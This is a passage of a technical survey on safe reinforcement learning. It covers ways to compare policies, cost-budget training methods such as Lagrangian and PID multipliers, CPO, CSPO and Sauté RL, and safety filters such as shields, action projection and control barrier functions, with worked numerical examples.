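A low EMCC can also come from a policy that has settled on an unsafe route. The TRPO version with a multiplier drove straight through the forbidden circle and had the lowest EMCC late in training, at 0.19. Its final cost of 9 was well over budget. EMCC also does not reflect severity, because a step of a violent crash counts the same as a step of brushing against a line. Measuring severity requires a cost that increases with the damage.

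### Places visited

The state-visitation distribution is the share of time a policy spends in each state, which Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe as part of the policy's "footprint". To compare two policies p and q, add up the absolute differences between their shares and halve the total:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the policies have no state in common.

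A floor of two by two cells has the start and the goal in opposite corners. One of the other two corners is a hazard and the other is clear. An episode lasts four time steps. Policy A goes from the start through the hazard to the goal and stays there for the last step. Policy B does the same but goes through the clear corner instead.

| Cell | Policy A | Policy B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
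| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hazard | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clear corner | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.5, so the distance is 0.25. If the hazard were harmless, the two policies would have equal returns and equal costs, but the distance would still be 0.25.

This distance does not depend on the order of visits. A robot that circles the four cells clockwise and one that circles them anticlockwise both spend a quarter of their time in each cell. The distance between their behaviours is therefore 0, although they move differently in every cell.

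It also ignores how far apart the cells are. A detour through the next room and a detour through another building would both give 0.25. Zhu and colleagues survey an alternative, optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. On the small floor, a quarter of policy A's time has to move from the hazard to the clear corner, two cells away, so the transport distance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the detour were ten cells away, it would be 2.5. The designer has to choose how to measure distance between cells, and walking distance may have little to do with danger.

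Counting how often a policy visits each state is hard for robots with many sensors. Dividing each of 24 sensor readings into ten ranges gives 10^24 cells, nearly all of which would stay empty. Kanervisto and colleagues instead fit overlapping bell curves to the states that all the policies visited. Then, for each policy, they shift the centres of the curves towards the states that policy visited. The distance between two policies depends on how far apart their shifted centres are.

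### Choices

The most direct way to compare two policies is to look at the actions they choose in the same state, but this alone can miss large differences in where they go. Kanervisto and colleagues give the example of a doorway, where a single different action decides whether an agent ever sees the other half of its world. Two policies that differ there can match in almost every state and still spend their time in different places. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) bounds the distance between visitation distributions at γ/(1−γ) times the average difference in action probabilities. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 99, so a difference of 1% could put two policies in almost entirely different states. The paper also shows that a difference in actions guarantees no minimum difference in visitation, since policies can choose differently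 and still visit the same states if every action leads to the same next state.

A disagreement state is a state in which two policies choose different actions. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, find such states by running the policies in a simulator and following each disagreement to see where it leads:

1. Run policy A from the start of an episode. In every state it reaches, also compute the action that policy B would take.
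2. When the two actions differ, save the state.
3. From the saved state, run each policy separately for k steps. Amitai and Amir used five steps in a game about crossing a road and ten in a driving simulator.
4. Compare the outcomes. They score the last state on each path by adding both policies' own estimates of its value, and rank disagreements by the gap between the two scores.
5. Return to the saved state, let A take its action, and continue until the next disagreement.

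They then swap the roles of A and B. Running both policies forward matters because many disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, but a few seconds later both are in the same lane. For a safety comparison, the reward and cost collected over the k steps are more useful than the policies' own value estimates. On the small floor, the policies disagree at the start. Two steps later both have reached the goal, but A has a cost of 1 and B has none.

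Amitai and Amir tested whether videos of the largest disagreements between policies help people compare them. In the road-crossing game, 74 participants tried to pick the better of two players. Those who watched disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than those who watched a separate summary of each player. A second study asked 45 participants which of two drivers showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement videos helped significantly on only one of the two pairs, and Amitai and Amir attribute most of that gain to an unlucky choice of clips in the separate summaries. The evidence is therefore weaker that these videos help people see how two competent policies differ, which is the question a safety constraint raises.

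Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) try to separate differences in preference from differences in ability in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They count a disagreement as a preference if both policies are confident in their actions, assign similar values to the state where they disagree, and assign similar values to the outcomes they each reach. In their example, a car has to merge into a lane with another car in it, and a safety-oriented policy can merge behind the other car while a speed-oriented one merges in front. However, each outcome is scored using that policy's own values, so the test can misclassify a constrained policy's lower values as a lack of ability.

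Amitai and Amir's procedure also requires each policy to always take the action it values most in a given state. That changes a policy that randomises to stay within its budget. With a budget of 0.3, the delivery robot takes the short route on 75% of trips. The fixed version takes it every time, as the unconstrained robot does, so the comparison finds no disagreement, even though the real policy has a quarter fewer collisions. Drawing actions at random instead would make identical policies appear to disagree, because two copies of the 75% policy would choose different routes on 37.5% of trips.

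For random policies, Yao and colleagues look for "diverging states", where the policies' most probable actions differ or have clearly different probabilities, and the same is true of the most probable next states. At the fork, this test would detect the gap between 75% and 100% if the threshold were 10 percentage points. It can still miss unusual actions. Rachum and colleagues describe a music service that plays one particular song for 10% of requests. The fault is visible only in the song's share of many requests, because no single choice of it looks wrong.

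A comparison also covers only the states that the leading policy reaches. If A always takes the long route, it never passes the loading bay, so a test led by A doesn't cover how B drives there. Letting B lead fixes this if B goes there on its own. But some states come up only after a few of A's actions followed by a few of B's. Yao and colleagues reach more of these by splitting the simulation at each state where the policies diverge and comparing them along both branches. The number of branches grows exponentially, so they cap the number of splits.

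Other recent work compares the rules behind policies' choices. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracted rules from policies that play Pac-Man, in which ghosts are safe to attack only while they are scared. Policies trained with PPO often ran into dangerous ghosts, and their rules rarely depended on whether a ghost was scared. The rules of policies trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, depended on this more often. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), teammates trained for the same task followed rules that differed nearly as much as those of opponents. Disagreement between policies is therefore weak evidence that a constraint had an effect, unless it exceeds the disagreement that comes from training with different random seeds.

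*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared whole records of language models' work on long tasks from before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of tool calls per task rose from 31 to 41. A second language model also described the differences within 30 pairs of records, each pair from the same task. Unlike a paired run from a saved state, a comparison of whole records does not isolate the effect of a single choice.

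Two policies that act identically in one environment can still act differently in another. Gross and colleagues tested five of the taxi policies that had behaved identically over five jobs on seven jobs instead. Two never finished, and the other three finished with probabilities of 18%, 94% and 100%.

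## Training a policy against a cost budget

Different algorithms produce different trained policies for the same cost budget, even though the best policy for that budget doesn't depend on the algorithm. This happens because training stops after a limited number of updates and each algorithm approaches the budget differently.

### Fixed penalties

The simplest method is to train PPO or TRPO on the reward r − wc, where r is the task reward, c is the cost, and the weight w is chosen in advance. If the trained policy's cost is too far from the budget, the designer has to pick another w and train again.

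*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how sensitive the result can be to the weight placed on the cost. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a safe region narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, TRPO produced ants that collected the reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, the ants never learned to earn any reward.

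Fixed penalties can cause such jumps even with perfect training, as in the two-route robot example. A heavy penalty may also interfere with learning. An ant that stumbles out of the safe region before it can run properly may learn to stay still and never discover a way of running that is worth the risk.

### Letting λ follow the cost

Lagrangian PPO replaces the fixed weight with the multiplier λ and adjusts it throughout training. Each cycle has three steps:

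1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost per episode, J_c.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a learning rate for λ.
3. Update the policy with PPO on the reward r − λc.

Suppose that d = 25, η = 0.02, λ starts at 0, and the first five measured costs are 60, 45, 30, 15 and 20.

| Cycle | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
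| 2 | 45 | 20 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | +0.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The cost halves between the first and third cycles, but the penalty weight λ keeps rising because every cycle over budget adds to it. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the cost has almost fallen to the budget of 25, and it pushes the cost well below that. At a cost of 15, the policy is probably giving up more reward than the constraint requires. λ then falls and the cost climbs again. The cost can pass 25 before λ starts to rise, and then the pattern repeats.

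*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this update as integral control, in which a controller responds to the sum of all past errors. In a run with a four-legged robot that presses buttons, λ and the cost oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Engineers know this pattern from badly tuned integral controllers.

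The delivery robot from the two-route example shows why the oscillation may never stop. Suppose training adjusts p, the probability of the short route, directly and in very small steps. The return rises by 4 per unit of p and the cost by 0.4, so with a budget of 0.1:

dp/dt = 4 − 0.4λ

dλ/dt = η(0.4p − 0.1)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −0.16η(p − 0.25)

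This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Unless p starts at exactly 25% and λ at exactly 10, p swings back and forth around 25% without settling. The average of p over training is 25%, but almost none of the individual policies along the way have that mixture. Stooke and colleagues draw on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which shows that curvature in the return and the cost can damp this oscillation. In the fork example, both are straight lines in p, so there is no curvature to damp it.

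λ can also rise much faster than it falls. A Safety Gym episode can cost as much as 1,000. With the settings in the table, one terrible cycle could add 0.02 × 975 = 19.5 to λ. One perfect cycle, with no cost at all, would subtract only 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. A policy that does badly early on can thus face an excessive penalty long after it has become safe.

Starting λ at a high value has the same effect. Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 for their simplest robot. The policies met the constraint, but their returns were substantially lower. At the table's rate, λ would need at least 2,000 cycles to fall from 1,000 to 0.

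A λ that is high enough early in training can be too low once the policy improves. When Achiam and colleagues trained the ant with an adjustable λ, it roughly met the constraint until about iteration 350. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose sharply. The ant had needed only a small penalty to stay in the safe region while it was slow, so λ was too low when it became fast.

### Damping the oscillation

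Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the integral, which makes a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of all errors so far) + K_D · (change in e))

Here e is the current error, J_c − d, and each of the three K values sets the strength of one term. With K_I = 0.02 and the other two at zero, λ takes the same values as in the table.

The proportional term responds to the current error. With K_P = 0.02 as well, the same five costs would give λ values of 1.4, 1.5, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.8. The penalty starts out twice as heavy as it would without this term and begins to ease in the third cycle, while the cost is still above budget. In a real run, the costs would change too, because the policy would respond to the new penalties. At the fork, the proportional term adds −0.16K_P · dp/dt to the spring equation, which acts as friction and makes p settle at 25%.

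The derivative term responds to changes in cost. Between the fourth and fifth cycles the cost rises from 15 to 20, so K_D = 0.02 would add 0.1 to λ even though the policy is still within budget. Stooke and colleagues describe this as acting predictively, but warn that it can make training unstable. On the button task, their controller damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

The integral term can still grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* observes that it increases rapidly when the budget is tight and the first policies are unsafe. The paper replaces the sum of past errors with a weighted average, so that old violations count for less. But an average of errors drops to zero once the policy is exactly on budget, and λ drops with it. If the budget binds, the policy needs a positive λ to stay within it, so this training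 should settle slightly over budget.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared PPO with a PID-controlled λ to ordinary Lagrangian PPO on nine simulated tasks, using five seeds and a cost budget of 25. Each run had 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. On seven of the nine tasks, the PID version returned to budget sooner after exceeding it. On the ant's running task, recovery took 8.9 epochs on average instead of 14.0. But the PID version also had more violations on seven tasks. One possible reason is that a well-damped policy's cost stays close to the budget, so random variation puts it over in about half of the epochs. The violation count also ignores size, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 60.

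Their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adds a correction to λ that applies only while the policy is over budget:

effective λ = λ + α · max(0, J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖²

The gradient ∇J_c measures how much a small change in the network's parameters changes the cost, and α is the fraction of the violation that the correction is meant to remove. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose the cost is 60, which exceeds the budget by 35, and α = 0.3. If the gradient has length 10, the correction adds about 0.1 to λ. If it has length 2, the cost responds more weakly, and the correction adds about 2.6. Ordinary Lagrangian PPO would use the same λ in both cases, so it could overshoot in the first and recover slowly in the second.

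The correction disappears as soon as the policy is back within budget. Belouadah and colleagues prove that, as a result, the same points satisfy the standard conditions for an optimum of the constrained problem with or without the correction. Setting α to 0 turns CSPO into ordinary Lagrangian PPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the correction.

CSPO recovered faster than Lagrangian PPO on all nine tasks. When a simulated point robot had to reach goals among hazards, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to recover, compared with 7.1 for Lagrangian PPO, and had 66 violations per run instead of 112. The evidence that scaling by the gradient matters is less consistent. APPO, an earlier method that adds a quadratic penalty without that scaling, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five running and swimming tasks. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's slower recoveries to deliberate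 caution when the cost is sensitive to changes in the policy. They also set α to 0.3 for the navigation tasks and 0.85 for the rest.

CSPO's correction can only strengthen the penalty, so it cannot compensate for a λ that is already too high. When λ started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, CSPO's policies earned less reward and kept leaving part of the budget unused.

### Keeping every update within budget

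Lagrangian methods wait for a violation and then correct it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to prevent the violation by adding the budget to TRPO's trust region. From the current policy π_k, each update looks for the new policy π that solves

maximise E[A_r]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

A_r is the reward advantage of an action, and A_c is its cost advantage, meaning how much more cost it leads to than the current policy's average. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. The first constraint keeps the new policy's predicted cost within budget. CPO recomputes the penalty for cost from scratch at each update, so past violations don't accumulate in it.

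Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the budget. For example, if the cost is 60 and a single update can lower it by at most 10, one update can't meet a budget of 25. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. In this example, three recovery steps would lower the cost to 50, 40 and then 30. The next update could meet the budget, so CPO would take the reward into account again. Because recovery steps ignore the reward, they can undo what the policy had learned about the task.

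The guarantee depends on three approximations. The first is that the predicted cost uses the states that the old policy visited, although the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, in absolute value. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee allows the policy to exceed its budget by up to 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee adds no information once ε is above about 0.07.

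The second approximation treats return and cost as linear near the current parameters, and the KL divergence as quadratic, which makes the problem solvable for a network with thousands of parameters. The third is that CPO estimates every quantity from a limited sample of episodes. Before accepting an update, CPO shortens the step until the estimated cost is acceptable, but that check relies on the same sample.

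Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin: besides a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state, they add a cost for the predicted probability of entering one soon. Training then penalizes a robot for getting too close to an unsafe state, even if it never enters one. In their experiments the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and in the simplest environments CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. But on one of the nine tasks that Belouadah and colleagues used, in which a simulated car presses buttons, CPO ended with a cost of 33 against a budget of 25.

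Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want a method that designers can stop at any moment and still be left with a safe policy. Their algorithm, based on a technique called safe gradient flow, allows a change Δ in the parameters only if

αh(J_c − d) + ∇J_c · Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0

The middle term is the same straight-line prediction that CPO uses. The last term is an allowance for curvature. If the step size h is small enough, this allowance is at least as large as any rise in cost that the straight line misses, so a policy within budget always leads to another one within budget. (In this formula α is a separate setting, unrelated to CSPO's.)

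The first term limits each update to using at most a fraction αh of the policy's remaining budget. In one experiment α was 1 and h was 0.5, so a policy with a cost of 15 and a budget of 25 could reach a cost of at most 20 after one update, 22.5 after two and 23.75 after three. The cost approaches the budget from below, rather than swinging above and below it as it tends to in Lagrangian training.

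With exact gradients, every new policy is guaranteed to be safe. With estimates from sampled episodes, each new policy is safe with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ if the sample is large enough, where δ is an error probability that the designer chooses. Even δ = 0.001 allows an average of up to three unsafe policies in 1,500 updates.

Mestres and colleagues ran five seeds of each method on a small navigation problem with five obstacles. One simulated robot could move in any direction and the other had to steer. They recorded the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit:

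| Method | Free-moving robot | Steering robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| Safe gradient flow | 99.96% | 99.83% |

CPO was almost as safe as the new method, which had a clearer advantage in the steering robot's return. The Lagrangian results depended partly on the choice of settings, since changing only the starting value of λ more than tripled the share of safe policies for the free-moving robot. That robot also started with a hand-built policy that steered away from obstacles. Such a policy may not be available for harder tasks, though safe gradient flow did recover when the steering robot started with a random and usually unsafe policy. The policies were simple formulas with adjustable weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with neural networks.

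### Letting the policy see its remaining budget

The policies described so far observe the environment but not how much cost they have already incurred in the episode. A robot that has used up its whole budget therefore acts just like one that has used none of it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to what the policy observes. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

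z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

While z is at least 0, the policy receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n at every step instead. These changes affect only the environment, so designers can train the policy with any standard algorithm.

Sauté RL is also designed to keep every episode within budget, not just the average. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips per episode and has a budget of one collision. Under a CMDP, a policy without memory takes the short route on a random quarter of trips. A policy whose input includes the remaining budget does best by taking the short route until its first collision and the long route after that.

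| Policy | Expected return | Expected collisions | Episodes with two or more collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route on a random 25% of trips | 70 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Short route until the first collision | 69.9 | 0.99 | 0% |

The two policies have nearly identical return and average cost, but the second never has more than one collision in an episode. It takes as many risks as an unconstrained robot at first and is completely cautious later. Someone who watched only the first trip would conclude that the constraint had no effect. Any comparison involving this policy has to include z in the state, along with the robot's position.

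The strict limit holds exactly only if n is infinite. With a finite n, going over budget brings only a finite penalty, and a policy may still exceed the budget if the reward is high enough. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution's value approaches that of the strict problem as n grows. But once the budget is used up, every action brings the same penalty, so training no longer favours safe actions over dangerous ones. If chance can push even a careful policy over budget, its behaviour afterwards could be arbitrary.

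The method also helps little when the budget is zero, because z then stays at 0 until the first violation and gives the policy no new information. For this reason, *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) left Sauté RL out of two walking and running tasks in which any fall broke the constraint.

Because the budget is part of the input, Sootla and colleagues can train a single network on many budgets by drawing a random budget for each episode. This is useful for studying behaviour, because a tester can run the same network with budgets of 5 and 25 and compare its actions. Any difference comes from the budget, since the seed and training history are the same.

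### Which checkpoint to keep

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at some point during training. In the five-cycle example, the policy from cycle 3 has a cost of 30 and exceeds the budget, while the policy from cycle 4, one update later in the same run, has a cost of 15 and looks very safe. Achiam and colleagues note that Lagrangian training guarantees a safe policy only at convergence, and a run that is still oscillating hasn't converged.

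Published averages can hide swings in cost. Belouadah and colleagues report the mean cost over the last 100 epochs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. If a run alternated between costs of 10 and 40, this mean would be 25, which is exactly the budget. Yet half of the run's checkpoints would be far over budget, and the other half would probably earn less reward than the budget allows.

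A designer could achieve that average by picking one of the saved policies at random before each episode, which would make the expected cost 25. At the fork, this would give the right mixture even though p never stops swinging around 25% during training. But a robot that is reckless in half of its episodes may be unacceptable whatever its average cost.

Another approach is to train policies whose performance drops little when their parameters change slightly. Mani and colleagues find the small parameter change that would most reduce the current policy's penalised return, compute the gradient at the changed policy, and apply it to the original one. In a simplified case where actions follow a normal distribution, this strengthens the updates from rare actions that turn out badly and weakens the updates from those that turn out well. For an action three standard deviations from the mean, at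 the setting they use as an illustration, the update is about 30% stronger than usual after a bad outcome and about 24% weaker after a good one.

They added this step to four existing algorithms, including CPO, PID-controlled TRPO and Sauté RL, and report better safety, better task performance or both on every task they tried. They tuned the new step's settings but not those of the original algorithms, which gives the new versions some advantage.

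Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the last 20 policies in a run all have a true cost of 25, which is exactly the budget. Because the measurements are noisy, about ten of the policies will appear to be within budget. The one with the lowest measured cost will look safest, but it is no safer than the others. Measuring it again on new episodes would reveal this, because the noise in the new measurement would be independent of the noise in the first.

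## Blocking or correcting unsafe actions

A safety filter blocks or replaces individual actions before the robot carries them out, whereas a cost budget changes the policy through training. The filter can prevent accidents from the first step of training, but the policy may still be dangerous without it.

### Shields that plan ahead

A shield is a filter that a computer builds from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write the rule in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule can concern a single moment, such as keeping at least one litre in a water tank, or a sequence, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds after opening it. Building the shield takes four steps:

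1. Translate the rule into a finite set of states and mark the unsafe ones.
2. Combine these with a coarse model of the environment. The model can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do to break it.
3. Treat the result as a game in which the environment moves and the system replies. Find every state from which the system can avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.
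4. In each of those states, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another of them.

The third step makes the shield act early. Suppose a robot is driving towards a ledge at speed 2, with five clear squares ahead. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves that many squares. If it speeds up to 3, two squares remain. Slowing to 2 on the next step uses up both, and slowing to 1 on the step after that takes the robot over the edge. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration, two steps before the robot would fall. If the robot stayed at speed 2 instead, three squares would remain and it could still stop.

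Designers can place the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of allowed actions, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe actions. Either way, the guarantee covers training and deployment, however badly the policy has learned, but it depends on the model's accuracy. If the floor is wet and braking takes longer than the model allows for, the shield can permit an action that ends in a fall.

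### Projection to the nearest safe action

Listing the allowed actions is impractical when an action consists of continuous numbers, such as a steering angle. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They assume that sensors report a safety signal c, such as a temperature, which must not exceed a limit C. A neural network estimates how strongly each part of the action a affects the signal in the current state. With these effects written as g, the prediction is

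next c ≈ c + g · a

where g · a multiplies each part of the action by its effect and adds up the results. If the prediction exceeds C, the filter corrects the action:

k = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))

safe action = a − k g

For example, a server room is at 24 degrees and has a limit of 25. The policy sets the workload to 1.5 and the fan to 0.5. Each unit of workload adds 2 degrees and each unit of fan speed removes 1, so g = (2, −1) and the predicted temperature is 26.5. This is 1.5 degrees over the limit, and the squared length of g is 5, so k = 1.5/5 = 0.3. The filter lowers the workload to 0.9 and raises the fan to 0.8, which brings the predicted temperature down to the limit.

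The formula requires that a safe action exists and that the correction involves only one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider the second requirement reasonable for avoiding obstacles, because only one obstacle is nearest at a time. Unlike a shield, their filter looks only one step ahead. A moving object can't stop instantly, so they set the limit a small distance short of each wall.

They report that training with the filter never violated a limit and converged faster than training without it. This result excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that they used to fit the network before training, some of which could end in a violation. They argue that a real plant would already have records of its past operation to learn from.

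### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes a robot slow down gradually as it nears danger. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, such as the distance to a wall in metres. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 4 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 1 metre away at up to 0.5 metres per second. The robot can keep getting closer but never hits the wall. If the robot is heavy, h also has to account for its braking distance.

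A filter can also cause odd behaviour. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies ATACOM, a filter closely related to control barrier functions. The original version weakened any movement perpendicular to the boundary of the safe region, including movement away from it, so a robot near the boundary had difficulty moving away. An observer could easily have blamed the robot's policy for this. The modified version weakens only movement towards the boundary. Magliano and colleagues report much faster learning and, in some cases, better final performance. Both versions guarantee safety only if the model of the robot and its constraints is perfect.

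### Is it the policy that becomes safe?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, by Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, describes a robot looking for treasure near a volcanic crater. The shortest route takes four moves and passes beside the crater. A robot that falls in a few times during training may settle on an overly cautious detour of eight moves. A shield that blocks the fatal move lets the robot find the short route, but the policy never learns that the blocked move is fatal, so it depends on the shield.

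The delivery robot shows why this happens. Suppose a filter caps its speed at 1 near the loading bay, and the policy proposes 3. The robot drives at 1. If the policy had proposed 1.5 or 10, the robot would still have driven at 1, reached the same next state and received the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy to propose a lower speed. Without the filter, the robot would drive past the loading bay at 3.

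The filter can also reduce the return. Suppose the floor is rough and a speed of 0.8 would earn the most. If the policy's proposals stay close to 3, the robot always drives at 1, so 0.8 is never tried during training.

### Action aliasing

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term "action aliasing" for this problem, in which projection turns many different unsafe actions into the same safe one. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compares two ways of including the filter in training.

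| | Filter as part of the environment | Filter as part of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action whose value training estimates | The proposed one | The one carried out |
| How training improves the proposal | Follows the slope of that value directly | Follows the slope back through the filter |
| Effect of aliasing | Different unsafe proposals have the same value | The filter's output doesn't change with the proposal |

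In the speed example, the robot carries out e = min(u, 1) when the policy proposes u. If the filter is part of the policy, the chain rule gives the slope for updating u:

dQ/du = (dQ/de) · (de/du)

Q is the estimated value of the action. For any u above 1, de/du is 0, so the slope of Q with respect to u is also 0. If the filter is part of the environment, the true value also stays constant for u above 1. But a neural network only approximates that value, and its errors can create a slope that moves the proposal. When an action has several parts, only the slope perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set disappears, so training can still move the action along the boundary.

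Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs, because the robot carries out the same actions either way. The training updates are also identical for some algorithms, such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which picks actions at random and estimates the values of states but not of actions. The designs differ for TD3, which always picks the same action in a given state and estimates that action's value.

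They tested both algorithms on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each result comes from seven training runs, each tested for ten episodes. With the filter in the environment, TD3's pendulum policy needed an average of 0.01 corrections per episode, while A2C's needed 170, which means it relied on the filter almost constantly. Policies trained on the same task with the same filter can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on it.

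TD3 usually performed worse when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. The average return on the quadrotor was −66, compared with −49, and some runs never converged.

#### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

r − w‖u − u_safe‖²

With w = 0.5, proposing a speed of 3 when the limit is 1 costs 2 points, and proposing 2.9 costs about 1.8. Lowering the proposal now pays. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights from 0.1 to 2. These are some of the results with the filter in the environment:

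| Task and algorithm | w | Corrections per episode, without and with penalty | Return, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | 0.5 | 170.0, 0.5 | −177.1, −24.6 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 2.0 | 194.2, 45.9 | −49.4, −42.8 |
| Building, TD3 | 1.0 | 17.2, 0.0 | −16.1, −23.1 |
| Obstacles, A2C | 1.0 | 56.9, 100.0 | −19.5, −50.2 |

The penalty worked well on the pendulum and the quadrotor, where staying safe and staying balanced require much the same actions. On the building task, TD3's policy stopped needing corrections but performed the task less well. With A2C at w = 2, however, corrections on the same task fell from 17.5 to 2.2 and the return rose slightly.

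On the obstacle task, the penalty was meant to reduce corrections but increased them. Even the smallest penalty weight raised A2C's corrections from 57 to 66 per episode. The best route passes close to obstacles, and Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety. That difficulty explains a lower return better than it explains more corrections.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing gradient, so the policy's update has to change instead. One method adds the squared size of the current correction to the training loss, which can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second network to predict the total of future penalties, which can also move proposed actions into the set's interior.

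A policy trained with the simpler version can get better at its task and still depend on the filter. On the quadrotor with w = 2, the simpler version raised TD3's return from −66 to −49, but corrections fell only from 200 to 193 per episode. With the second network, the return was −44 and corrections fell to 135. For TD3, at least one of these versions always matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment, but including the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

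### Filtering probabilities

When the constraint is a budget on expected cost, a shield that blocks every risky action can't produce the best policy. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip, the shield would ban the delivery robot's short route and reduce the return from 7 to 6.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a shield that instead filters the policy's action probabilities. Like Sauté RL, it adds the remaining budget to what the policy observes. A separate backup critic network estimates the lowest future cost still possible after each action. If the average cost of the policy's mixture of actions would exceed the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the safest action with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.

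At the fork, suppose the policy proposes the short route on every trip. Its expected cost is 0.4, the long route's is 0 and the budget is 0.1. The shield gives the long route a probability of

(0.4 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0) = 0.75

which leaves the short route with 25%, exactly the best mixture. But if the policy had proposed the short route on only half of its trips, the shield would also have reduced that to 25%. In this example, aliasing affects the probabilities just as it affected the speeds.

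Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost of a shielded policy is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

Here x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The starting budget must be at least about as large as the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. ProSh needs no model of the environment, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. With γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.05 and costs of at most 1 per step, the cost could exceed the budget by 10 out of a possible 100. Early in training, when the policy is worst, the critic is also likely to be least accurate, so the guarantee is weakest. A designer can leave a margin by starting with a smaller budget. The proof that shielding doesn't exclude the best policy covers only environments without randomness.

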